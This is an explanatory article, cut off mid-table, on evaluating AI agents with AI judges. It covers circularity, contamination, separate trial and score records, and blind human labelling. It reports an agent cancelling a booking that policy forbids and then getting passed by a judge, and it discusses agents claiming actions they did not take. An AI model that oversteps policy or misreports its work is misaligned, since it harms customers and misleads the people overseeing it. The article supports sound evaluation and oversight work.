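# Circularity and contamination in evaluating AI agents with AI judges

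## What AI judges do and how a score can depend on itself

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, and chooses its own next step. Developers test agents before release, and companies monitor them afterwards. In both cases, a second language model increasingly decides whether the agent did its job. This model, called the AI judge, receives a record of what the agent did and returns a pass, a fail or a score. Researchers call the practice LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). The scores cost little, but they can be misleading when the judge, the agent, the human graders and the test data are not independent of one another.

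*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes one test of this kind, from the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench. A customer, played by a language model, asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy does not allow the cancellation, so the agent should refuse, but it calls the cancellation tool and the database records a cancelled booking. The conversation ends politely. An AI judge that reads the conversation passes the agent, but a program that compares the final database with the correct one fails it.

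Most of the terms for analyzing this case come from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in January 2026. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. Here the inputs are the customer's request, the policy and the booking data, and success means that the booking survives. A trial is one attempt at a task (Im's word is "episode"). Evaluators usually run several trials of each task because language models behave differently from run to run. The transcript is the full record of a trial: the messages, tool calls, tool results and any reasoning the agent wrote down. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. In the guide's example, an agent may finish with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

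The database comparison also needs a reference answer, which the benchmark's designers fixed before any agent attempted the task. Many papers call this the gold answer. It may be a correct end state, a number, or a list of facts that a good reply must contain. For the cancellation task, the reference answer contains no action that changes the database.

A grader is anything that scores some aspect of a trial, and Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. A code check is ordinary software, such as a unit test, a string match or a comparison of two databases. It is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it tends to reject correct work in an unexpected form. For example, when the expected answer was 96.124991…, one code check marked 96.12 wrong. An AI judge is a language model with a prompt, often including a rubric that spells out the criteria. It can handle free-form text, but it costs more than code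 and may give different verdicts on different runs. Evaluators check AI judges against human graders, who are slow and expensive. Many evaluations combine different kinds of grader. Anthropic's example evaluation for an agent that handles refunds uses code to check whether the refund went through and an AI judge to grade whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

In the cancellation trial the two graders worked from different evidence. Im gave the judge the customer's scenario and the transcript, including the tool call that cancelled the booking, but not the policy or the reference answer, which mirrors common practice in companies. The database comparison used only the end state and the reference answer, not the conversation. The comparison is not always the more trustworthy of the two. Anthropic reports that in a flight-booking task from the same benchmark,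 Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and so reached a better solution for the customer than the designers had foreseen, but the evaluation marked that trial as a failure too.

### Why AI models do the grading

Language models are used as judges mainly because many tasks lack a reference answer or a database to compare it with. What counts as a comprehensive or well-sourced market survey depends on what the survey is for, and experts may disagree about it. A customer's question can have several good answers. Reference answers are even scarcer outside benchmarks, because nobody who runs a deployed service has usually worked out in advance how each customer's case should end. Software testers have long known this as the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever mechanism decides if a program ran correctly.

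People could read the transcripts instead, but there are a lot of them. Im ran 2,160 trials and had two people label 120 of them. RAND, an American research institute, describes expert grading as costly and slow, and says that traditional automatic metrics fail on open-ended tasks that graders score by rubric.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is official guidance written for a group of nine countries and the European Union. It allows evaluators to use AI judges with detailed rubrics where software cannot verify the answer, provided that they validate the verdicts against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automating an evaluation favours whatever a machine can score easily, so evaluators may measure a convenient proxy instead of what matters. The guidance covers tests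 of models and mostly leaves agents to other guides, though the Network considers the same practices applicable to many agent evaluations.

### Reliability and validity

An AI judge is a measuring instrument, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes its errors using established terms from the social sciences. Researchers start with a loose concept, such as good customer service, and narrow it to a workable definition, such as "the agent handled the request as the policy allows". They then choose a scoring procedure, such as a certain judge with a certain prompt. Any gap between the resulting scores and the definition is measurement error. Random error is a problem of reliability, because the same procedure gives different results when someone repeats it. Systematic error pushes the results in the same direction every time and is a problem of validity.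 Validity is the extent to which the scores reflect what the researchers set out to measure.

Reliability is easier to test than validity. An evaluator runs the judge twice on the same transcripts and counts how often the verdicts match, with no human help. Testing validity requires a standard outside the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that compares two answers and always prefers the first. Its verdicts repeat perfectly but don't depend on anything in the answers. Similarly, if the airline judge passed every conversation that ended courteously, it would be very reliable, but it would be measuring courtesy. That score might be valid for an evaluator who wanted to measure courtesy, because a judge's validity always depends on what it is used for.

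### Sensitivity and specificity

Evaluators measure a judge's errors with a calibration set, a collection of trials that each have both the judge's verdict and a human label, meaning a person's verdict on the same trial. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) treat the human label as the truth, assuming that people either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. They describe the judge with two rates. Sensitivity is the share of trials humans pass that the judge also passes. Specificity is the share of trials humans fail that the judge also fails.

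One of their examples uses a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If human graders pass 100 of 200 hypothetical trials, those rates give the following counts.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans pass | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Humans fail | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The judge passed 120 of the 200 trials, or 60%, while humans passed 50%. The judge's pass rate is higher because it wrongly passed 30 trials and wrongly failed only 10. A trial with a forbidden cancellation that the judge missed would be among the 30.

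Neither sensitivity nor specificity is informative alone. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and as Lee and colleagues point out, it produces a score of 100% whatever the true quality of the work. Such a judge can still have a high rate of simple agreement with humans. If humans passed 180 of the 200 trials, it would agree with them 90% of the time.

The table also doesn't show how the judge's errors are divided between agents. Suppose the 200 trials came from two agents, 100 each, and humans passed 50 from each. The judge correctly passes 45 of each agent's good trials. It wrongly passes 10 of the first agent's bad trials and 20 of the second's. Every count in the table stays the same, but the judge's pass rate is now 55% for the first agent and 65% for the second, although humans found no difference between them. An evaluator who knew only the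 judge's overall rates of 0.9 and 0.7 would conclude from these scores that the second agent is better. Errors can be uneven for many reasons, one of which is some connection between the second agent and the judge.

### Circularity and contamination

A score is circular when it partly measures agreement with the judge's signal because the judge shares a source with the agent or the labels. The judge's signal is whatever leads it to pass one piece of work and fail another.

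A simple example comes from research on search engines, where BM25 is a classic method that ranks documents by keywords. Suppose an evaluator declares BM25's top 20 results to be the relevant documents for each query, as in the University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, and then scores every search method by how many of its top 20 results are relevant. BM25 gets 20 out of 20 on every query, regardless of what the documents contain. A rival that finds 20 documents people would like better, 8 of which are on BM25's list, gets 8 out of 20. If its developers improve it by replacing two of those 8 with better documents that are not on the list, its score falls to 6. The test is perfectly reliable, in that rerunning it gives the same scores, but no method can beat BM25 on it.

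Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, use a version with the top ten results and remark that nobody would accept such an evaluation, except for limited purposes such as making a system more efficient. The exception makes sense because someone who wants a faster copy of BM25 does want to measure agreement with BM25. When a language model replaces BM25, the circularity is harder to see, because the judge and the system being judged overlap only partly and no score is suspiciously perfect, but it still limits what the test can detect. Dietz and colleagues quote the researcher Ian Soboroff's warning that a language model that writes the correct answers for a test becomes the ceiling on performance in that test.

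Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that a better model does not remove the problem and compares the arrangement to a fifth-grader grading their own essays. The resulting scores mix up whether a text sounds like something a language model would write with whether it meets the user's need. Dietz writes that using one language model to judge another's output makes the evaluation invalid. The fifth-grader comparison supports a weaker claim, that there is reason to expect bias wherever the judge and the system it judges have something in common. The size of the bias depends on how much they share, and only a comparison with independent human verdicts can reveal it.

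A developer can take over parts of a judge's method without intending to, through training data, design choices or shared rules of thumb, as Dietz and colleagues observe. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on automatic grading of written reports, adds that using the same underlying model, or even a similar prompt, may be enough to create this overlap. In Im's airline trial, for example, the same OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, played the agent, the customer and the judge. One trial cannot show whether sharing a model contributed to the pass, since the judge also lacked the policy. To guard against such overlap, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses three separate model families for generation, verification and judging, and has human annotators decide which way a verdict should move.

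Much of this thinking developed in search and question answering, where judges grade a text or a list of documents. It applies most directly to agents when a judge grades the transcript. Unlike essays, agents also offer a way to avoid the circularity, because their outcomes, such as whether a booking exists in a database, don't depend on any model's taste in prose.

Contamination occurs when test questions, answers, grading material or earlier scores end up where they change what the test measures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of the familiar form, in which a system trained on a benchmark's contents scores higher than it would on unseen questions. Transcripts can also be a source of contamination. The Network defines a transcript more broadly than Anthropic does and allows it to include scores from previous analyses, so a judge given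 such a transcript could have an earlier verdict in its input when it produces its own.

Circularity and contamination can each occur without the other. An agent that has memorised the reference answers will pass a code check that involves no AI judge, and a judge can favour the style of a related model even if no test material has leaked. Both occur when, for example, a developer trains an agent on the judge's rubric. Dietz and colleagues also use "contamination" for cases where a system absorbs a judge's method by accident.

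In evaluations of agents, dependence can arise in four ways. The judge and the agent may be the same model, belong to the same model family, or be related because one learned from the other's output. The developer may have built or tuned the agent with the judge, for instance by keeping only the training examples that the judge passed. Test material may reach the agent through its training data or through files and web pages it can open during a trial. Finally, people may use the scores as labels or to select test data, as when a reviewer simply confirms the verdict on the screen or a team builds its next test set from the trials that the judge failed.

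## Recording what an agent did apart from its scores

To find any of these connections later, an evaluator has to know which judge gave a verdict, what that judge had read, and whether the evidence has changed since. This is much easier if nobody edits the records of what happened in a trial. Every opinion about the trial, whether from software, an AI judge or a person, goes into a separate record that points back to the trial's records. When an opinion changes, someone adds a new opinion record.

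Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, documents a case where the grader's actions were recorded as the agent's. Liu audited the published files of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of agents. One of HAL's tests is the airline part of TAU-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. The test software keeps a list of every action that runs in the environment. To work out the correct end state, the grader resets the data and runs the reference actions through the same function, which adds them to the same list. HAL then stored the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools but the stored list contained the complete correct sequence, so a judge given that list would see a perfect performance.

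### Seven kinds of record

One workable layout has seven kinds of record.

| Record | Main fields | After writing | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request, starting data, policy, success criteria, version | Fixed; a correction creates a new version | Evaluators; the agent sees only its instructions and tools |
| Trial | Task version, agent, exact model version, prompt, tools, seed, how the trial ended | Fixed | Evaluators; not human labellers, who should not know which agent they are grading |
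| Event log | Messages, tool calls, tool results and database writes, in order | Fixed | Judges and labellers |
| End-state snapshot | Database or files when the trial ended | Fixed | Code checks and labellers; judges if the design allows |
| Reference answer | Correct end state or required facts, author, version | Fixed; a correction creates a new version | Code checks; judges if the design allows; never the agent |
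| Score record | Verdict, grader and version, prompt, evidence used, date | Accepts new entries | Analysts; not the agent, the labellers or other judges |
| Human label | Verdict, reason, labeller, version of the instructions, date | Accepts new entries | Analysts; not the judge under test |

A trial record needs many fields because an agent's results depend on more than its model. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) defines the system under test as the model with its settings, the prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, and notes that changing any of them may change the results. In *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026), Menzo, Fleming and colleagues propose recording both the configuration the evaluator requested and the one that ran. For example, a request for "gpt-4.1-mini" may resolve to the version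 dated 14 April 2025. They also want the record to include any human intervention, the resources used and how the trial ended, so that a server crash isn't mistaken for an error by the agent. A seed fixes the test software's random choices, but it can't guarantee that a hosted model will give the same output again.

A trial identifier copied into every other record links them all, and it should carry no meaning. Im's identifiers look like TB-airline-1-C0-R1@gpt-4.1-mini, which reveals the agent's model and the experimental condition, so Im kept the list matching identifiers to trials in a file that the labellers never saw. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) applies the same idea to the agent. The process that runs the agent never loads the file of correct answers, and the evaluator uses an opaque identifier to match the agent's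 outputs to those answers only at scoring time. The evaluator counts a row with no match as missing instead of dropping it.

A score record should also include a checksum, a short code computed from the contents of the evidence file. If anyone later alters the transcript, the code will no longer match. The record should also keep a history of the verdict. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) stores each classification of an event as a separate record, with the rule applied, the rationale, the time and the signature of whoever classified the event.

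### The agent's account and the environment's evidence

The event log contains the agent's messages and reasoning, along with tool results and database writes that come from the environment. The messages and reasoning prove only that the agent wrote them. When an agent tells a customer "I have checked your booking", the log supports the claim only if it also contains a lookup and its result.

An agent may write a tool call that the environment never carries out, so *Organising Trajectory Evidence* distinguishes proposed calls from executed ones. In some trials of Im's experiment, a safeguard could reject a database write before it ran. Im stored the rejected drafts outside the conversation and counted a write as executed only if a tool result without an error followed the call.

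*EnvOS* (2026), which concerns agents that operate ordinary computer programs, asks for stronger proof of a change. Both an entry in the event log and a snapshot of the affected database row must confirm it. The paper also separates the application's state from what the agent has seen of it. In its schematic example, a clinic session moves to a new location while the agent is working. A grader that sees only the final database can't tell an agent that ignored the new location from one that never received it.

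Gaps in a log are harder to interpret than its entries. If a log contains no identity check, the agent may have skipped the check or the logging software may have cut off the record of it. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) addresses this by marking each field as observed, derived or unknown, and by recording which channels the software captured and whether it truncated anything. A reader can conclude that something did not happen only if the relevant channel is complete. In one of Im's retail trials, a model that checked proposed writes rejected legitimate requests because its shortened copy of the conversation left out the customer's authentication.

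Liu recommends tagging every recorded action with its origin. Removing the grader's actions afterwards is unreliable, because in some HAL records they sit in the middle of the list, and trimming only the end misses them. Among records whose reference answer has at least two actions, not counting actions that end the trial, replaying the stored list reproduced the recorded score in 70% of cases, and in 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions.

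### The policy_event_trace format

Im's study produced one structured record per trial in a format called policy_event_trace. Each record gives the trial's identifiers, which safeguards were on, the final state, and whether a database write went through. It also lists the points at which a safeguard could step in or a write could occur, each with a status: disabled, skipped, executed or not reached.

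Under the evidence rule, an event counts as executed only if it includes a reference to a session, tool call, stored file or checkpoint. This prevents the system from recording a verification based on an agent's claim or a software default value alone. The reference only shows where the evidence is, so somebody still has to check that the evidence supports the entry.

Under the denominator rule, task criteria fixed before the run determine which trials a rate is calculated over, regardless of how the trials end. Suppose that 40 trials involve a cancellation that the policy forbids, and that the agent refuses in 30 and cancels in 10. The rate of forbidden cancellations is 25%. If an analyst instead selects the trials afterwards by looking for conversations that mention a policy problem, and 8 of the 10 cancellations went through without any such mention, those 8 look like ordinary successes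 and are left out. The rate falls to 2 in 32, or about 6%. This method is most likely to miss the worst failures, because an agent that overlooks a rule has no reason to mention it.

If nobody defines a rate's denominator in advance, it may be impossible to recover later. In *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026), 11 of 69 production tasks had at least one completed verification, but the records did not establish which tasks should have had one. The paper therefore reports the counts without calculating an overall coverage rate.

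"Not graded" has to be recorded as its own value, because a fixed denominator doesn't help if missing scores become zeros. TAU-bench grades a trial only when it formally ends, and HAL's general-purpose agent often stopped without triggering that ending. Liu found that the grader had run on 51% of its trials, compared with 98% for an agent built for the benchmark. HAL stored the ungraded trials as failures. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, grading the missing trials raised the general agent's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43 and closed a 13-point gap between the two agents. Much of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, but in 23 of the ungraded trials the agent had correctly made a required write.

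### The airline cancellation as a set of records

The cancellation trial from tau2-bench, laid out this way, gives the following records.

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Airline task 1, from a fixed version of tau2-bench: a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel |
| Trial | Agent: GPT-4.1 mini, version of 14 April 2025; safeguards off; first of three repetitions |
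| Event log | The conversation; a call to the cancellation tool; a result without an error; a polite ending |
| End-state snapshot | Reservation cancelled |
| Reference answer | No action that changes the database |
| Score record 1 | Grader: database comparison. Evidence: end state and reference answer. Verdict: fail |
| Score record 2 | Grader: GPT-4.1 mini, temperature 0.4, two calls. Evidence: customer's scenario and transcript, with long tool results cut to 600 characters. Verdict: pass |
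| Human label | A separate entry for each person who labels the trial |

The two scores contradict each other, but each accurately records what a grader returned, so neither needs correcting. If the table had a single "success" column, the evaluator would have to discard one. The evidence fields also show where to look for an explanation.

The same layout also works when the reference answer is wrong. If the benchmark's designers decided that a loophole like the one Claude Opus 4.5 found was legitimate, they would publish a new version of the reference answer and grade the stored trial against it. The original failing score would stay on record with the old version, so anyone comparing the two scores could see that only the reference answer had changed.

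### Scoring old trials again

Stored trials let an evaluator try a new judge without running the agent again. Im re-judged 120 of them with two stronger models, for $3.06 and $6.96. The savings per trial were modest, since the strongest judge cost about 3 cents per verdict, while running and judging a trial in the main experiment had cost 4 to 5 cents. The more important benefit is that every judge read the same trials, so differences between their verdicts could not come from the agent behaving differently. Im had also stored both of the judge's calls for each trial, and could test another way of settling ties by recalculating, at no cost.

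Re-scoring also separates a change in the agent from a change in the judge. Suppose a company's agent scored 60% in January, and a new version scores 70% in June under a new judge. The company runs the new judge on January's stored trials and gets 68%, so about 8 points of the apparent improvement came from the change of judge and about 2 from the agent. If the old judge is still available, the company can also run it on June's trials. If the two judges give very different estimates of the gain, at least one of them treats the two versions differently, and only human labels could show which estimate is closer to the truth.

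Re-scoring stored trials is a new measurement and can introduce its own errors. Liu re-graded 800 stored airline trials from tau2-bench under a newer release that had changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks. The verdict flipped in 77 trials, in both directions, and two models swapped places. For the telecom tasks, the software chose how to rebuild the environment by checking for one exact agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the software rebuilt their environments without the customer's tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the software reported them without a warning. Liu proposes that benchmarks pin the grader's version and publish the differences whenever they re-grade. Before re-grading, it is sensible to check that the old grader reproduces the old scores on the stored trials.

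Human labels benefit in the same way. When Im's labellers added a rule about customers who end a conversation early, they could identify the 7 trials it affected and write a justification for each. Before labelling, an audit found that the software preparing the trials was cutting off tool results, so Im fixed the fault and regenerated the material. If the fault had surfaced after labelling, a record of what each labeller saw would have shown which labels to redo.

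### How current tools store trials and scores

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, can run an agent first and score it later. According to Inspect's *Scoring Workflow*, an evaluator can apply several judges to one stored log. By default, Inspect writes a new file with the new scores beside the old ones, though the evaluator can choose to overwrite the old scores. According to Inspect's *Log Files*, when a person corrects a score, the log keeps the original and records who changed it and why. But the same file holds the agent's output, the reference answer and the scores, so giving a judge or labeller the whole log also gives them the answers. Inspect also has commands that exclude finished trials from the results or score them as empty attempts. Both have legitimate uses, but an evaluator should decide when to use them before seeing any scores.

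Other formats cover only the agent's behaviour. The *Agent Data Protocol* (2025), designed for training data, represents a trial as alternating actions and observations, and labels text observations as coming from the user or the environment. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* goes further by recording a source for each step and keeping the agent's message, reasoning and tool calls in different fields from the environment's response, which refers back to the call that produced it. Its core fields record costs and token counts but no verdict. Transluce, which makes software for importing these files, describes Harbor's trial folder as having one subfolder for the agent and another for the verifier. Other developers have also adopted ATIF, including NVIDIA, whose software can write one ATIF file per agent run.

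*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared format for evaluation results and a public collection covering more than 22,000 models. Nobody edits an accepted record. A correction is added as a new record, with a pointer from the old one, and a retracted record stays in place with a flag and a reason. The collection keeps contradictory results, such as the scores of 63.7 and 48.8 that different evaluation software produced for the same model on the same benchmark. The format also keeps the judge model and its prompt template when the source log names them.

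For single trials, though, *Every Eval Ever* puts the reference answer, the transcript and the score in one row. It also computes an identifier from the question and reference answer, so correcting the reference answer changes the identifier. When one of its converters finds no numeric score for an item, it writes a zero and marks the answer incorrect, so HAL's ungraded trials were recorded as failures.

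Publishing transcripts lets outsiders find such faults. Im published the traces, prompts, verdicts and original labels. HAL publishes its logs in encrypted form with a script to decrypt them, and Liu audited them without running any agents. HAL's maintainers confirmed three errors within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard. The archived files have not changed, so anyone who uses them still has to remove the grader's actions. Liu could separate these from the agent's actions only because HAL had also kept the raw logs.

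### The precedent in search research

Search researchers have kept systems' output separate from their scores since the 1990s at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises. Each participating group submits a run, a file that lists in order the documents its system returned for each query. The organisers pool the top documents from many runs, and human assessors judge them without knowing which system found them. Their judgements go into a second file, which holds only the query, the document and its relevance. A small program calculates the scores from the two files.

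Since the judgements don't mention any system, researchers can use them to score a search engine built years later, and they can re-score old runs when someone revises the judgements. Labels for agent transcripts are harder to reuse, because every trial produces a new transcript that needs its own label, whereas many search engines return the same document and can share one judgement. Reference answers and end-state checks are closer to TREC's judgements because they can be reused across trials. TREC also has a problem with missing scores. Its standard measures usually count unjudged documents as irrelevant, which penalises a system that finds relevant documents outside the pool.

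### Storage, privacy and replay

Agent logs can run to several gigabytes, largely because an agent typically sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each of 100 steps adds one message, storing every request in full means keeping 5,050 messages instead of 100. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses the rest, which has made logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller. By default it keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few model calls and for errors. An evaluator who has to save more space should shorten the copy that goes to the judge and keep the stored original whole, because later judges can't recover anything removed from the log.

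Privacy is less of a problem in benchmarks like Im's, where a language model plays the customer. Transcripts from a real airline contain names, bookings and sometimes payment details, which people reading a score rarely need. Keeping personal details in a separate store, with placeholders in the log, limits who sees them. It also makes it easier to keep a permanent log while following laws that let customers demand erasure. The company can delete the details and note the deletion, although a judge may then be unable to re-score that trial properly.

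How much an evaluator must save depends on whether the environment can be rebuilt. In *AgentMercury* (2026), the simulated business starts from a seeded state and responds to each action in a fixed way, so software can reconstruct the final state from the starting state and the list of actions. A live website or another company's booking system can't be reconstructed this way, so the evaluator has to save the pages and results the agent received, as well as the end state, during the trial. Even then, the stored trial can only show how the environment responded to what the agent did. To find out what would have happened if the agent had refused the cancellation, the evaluator has to run a new trial.

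## Collecting human labels that the judge has not influenced

Once the trials are recorded, people can label a sample of them, and the evaluator can compare their verdicts with the judge's. The comparison is informative only if the judge did not influence the labellers. A labeller who has seen the judge's verdict may repeat it, and their agreement is then not evidence that the judge is accurate.

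### The labelling procedure

The evaluator starts by defining each quality separately. Im asked for three labels per trial: whether the agent handled the task, whether it followed the policy, and whether it made the right decision about changing the database. None of these definitions depends on a grader's output. With a single "success" label, each labeller would have had to decide how much a satisfied customer makes up for a forbidden cancellation, and two labellers could easily have disagreed. Anthropic's test for whether a task is clear enough is that two domain experts, working independently, should reach the same verdict.

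The evaluator next chooses which trials people will label. A simple random sample is the easiest to analyse, but it may contain very few of the failures that matter most. To avoid this, the evaluator can use a stratified sample, dividing the trials into groups and drawing a set number from each. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 stored trials contain a database write that the task didn't call for. The evaluator draws 50 of those and 50 of the other 900, so each label represents 2 trials in the first group and 18 in the second. If labellers mark 40 trials as failures in the first group and 5 in the second, the raw failure rate is 45%, but the weighted estimate is (40 × 2 + 5 × 18) / 1,000, or 17%. The evaluator has to record these weights when drawing the sample, because no one can work them out from the labels alone.

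Labellers then receive the transcript, the policy and the end state. They should not see the judge's verdict or explanation, the name of the agent's model, or the reference answer. A well-known model name could sway them, and a labeller with the reference answer may just compare the agent's result with it and repeat any mistake the benchmark's designers made. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of AI forecasting, hid the model's identity and the judge's output from human raters on 170 randomly drawn events. Replacing the model's name with a meaningless trial identifier may not be enough, since some agents name their own model in the conversation. Somebody has to search the transcripts for such mentions and mask them.

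Two people label each trial without consulting each other, and each writes a short reason for every pass or fail. Where they disagree, a third person (or the two together) decides which label stands and writes down why, citing the policy or the log. The adjudicator doesn't see the judge's verdict either. The first labels stay on file so that the evaluator can measure how often the labellers agreed, which can't be done from the single label left after adjudication. Im also released the adjudication records.

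### Why labellers should not see an AI suggestion first

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even an uninformative one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) summarises Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's demonstration, in which participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. They answered 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65. An AI's suggested label will probably influence people more than the wheel did, because it is usually plausible.

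*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how AI suggestions affect human labels in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and marked which of 20 themes each contained. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's suggested themes, either as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as highlights already on the form.

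The unaided crowd confirmed 40% of GPT-4's suggestions, while crowds that had seen the suggestions confirmed 81–87%, depending on the format. Naming AI as the source did not prevent the effect. The unaided crowd found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while a crowd that had seen GPT-4's text suggestions found it in 19.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model assigns themes the crowd workers didn't choose or misses themes they did choose. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Its own labels were the same in both comparisons, so the improvement came entirely from the change in the human labels. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, scored 0.44 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

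The experiment shows that a model's score against labels made with the suggestions is weak evidence of how it would compare with people working alone. It can't show that the suggestions made the labels worse, because the themes have no known correct answers. The effect may be smaller elsewhere, because the task was deliberately ambiguous, the workers had no special expertise, and both models are now old. Many questions about an agent's trial are more factual, such as whether the agent looked up a booking before cancelling it.

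People also accept wrong AI suggestions on factual tasks. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions for greenhouse gas emissions in company reports, where a table gives the correct figure. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions than those who didn't. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation, and bonus payments for accuracy made no consistent difference. The experiment only compared ways of reviewing suggestions, so it doesn't measure how much better people would have done without them. But many review screens have the weakness it exposes, because they let reviewers agree with the AI in one click but require a paragraph to disagree. This is also a reason to ask blind labellers for a written reason for passes as well as fails.

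### The case for assistance

Beck and colleagues write that AI assistance can cut labelling jobs from weeks to days, and that people who correct AI labels can be more accurate than the AI alone. Fatigue also doesn't affect a language model's labels. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on historical documents, reports earlier research finding that even GPT-3 produced usable labels at a fraction of the cost of human labelling, though quality fell on subtle distinctions and specialist material.

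Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's suggestions did not save workers time. Workers spent 54 seconds per excerpt unaided and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions, although the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted workers reported more confidence in their answers and were more consistent with one another, but labellers who see the same suggestion tend to agree whether or not it is right. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that errors in AI-assisted labels are more systematic than those people make alone. Adding more labellers helps to average out random errors, but it does not remove an error that all of them took from the same suggestion.

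Suggestions from a model may be acceptable when a team wants a rough sorting of its transcripts. If the labels will test a judge, people should label without seeing suggestions, at least where these would come from that judge or a similar model. Using a different model is only a partial safeguard, because models can agree with each other more than with people. When Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4's labels as the truth, Llama scored 0.62, compared with 0.44 when they used the unaided crowd's labels.

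Some designs still use AI to try to save reviewers some work. *Double Triangle Annotation* shows them two conflicting AI outputs instead of one suggestion to accept or reject. Reviewers must then choose between the outputs, but this doesn't help when both models make the same mistake. An essay from the University of New Hampshire, *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, warns that reviewers may approve AI output with a quick "looks good to me". It proposes that people do the first step themselves and AI then extend their work to similar cases. A team that uses AI assistance can also measure its effect by having people label a random portion of the trials without seeing the AI output, then comparing those labels with the assisted ones.

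### Criteria drift and rubric versions

Blind labellers may still change their criteria as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced developers grade a language model's outputs, mostly lists of names extracted from tweets. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues called the resulting changes criteria drift. Some developers added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an old one. Two developers at first failed any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists they wanted to accept those in which most entries were proper nouns.

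A new criterion may capture something the developer had always cared about but hadn't put into words, whereas the relaxed rule about proper nouns may have lowered the standard to suit what the model could do. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, and raises the question of how far this is a genuine change of standard and how far a reaction to those particular outputs. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the matter, since new outputs keep raising new questions. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they read more homework, then go back and regrade.

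An evaluator can let most of the drift happen early by having labellers grade a pilot batch, discuss it and write the first version of the rubric. The pilot trials stay out of the calibration set. Each later change to the rubric gets a new version number, a date and a written reason. Labellers then reconsider every trial that the new wording affects, as with Im's rule about customers who end a conversation early.

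When a team revises a labeling rule, the choice of trials to relabel matters as much as the new wording. Suppose a judge agrees with the labels on 160 of 200 trials. The team reviews only the 40 disagreements and changes 20 labels to match the judge, so agreement rises from 80% to 90%. If reviewing the other 160 trials would have changed 5% of their labels, 8 more trials would have become disagreements, and agreement would have been 86%. A disagreement with the judge can be a good reason to revisit an unclear rule, but people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts should rewrite the rule and apply it to every trial it affects. Reporting the judge's results under both the old and new rules lets readers see how much the revision improved them.

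### Cohen's kappa

The two labellers' original verdicts show how well people agree on a quality. The simplest measure is the share of trials on which they give the same verdict, but two people who pass nearly everything will agree often even if they pay no attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each assigned verdicts at random but kept its own overall pass rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table gives two hypothetical sets of 100 trials.

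| | Mostly passes | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 70 | 40 |
| Both fail | 10 | 40 |
| Only labeller A passes | 10 | 10 |
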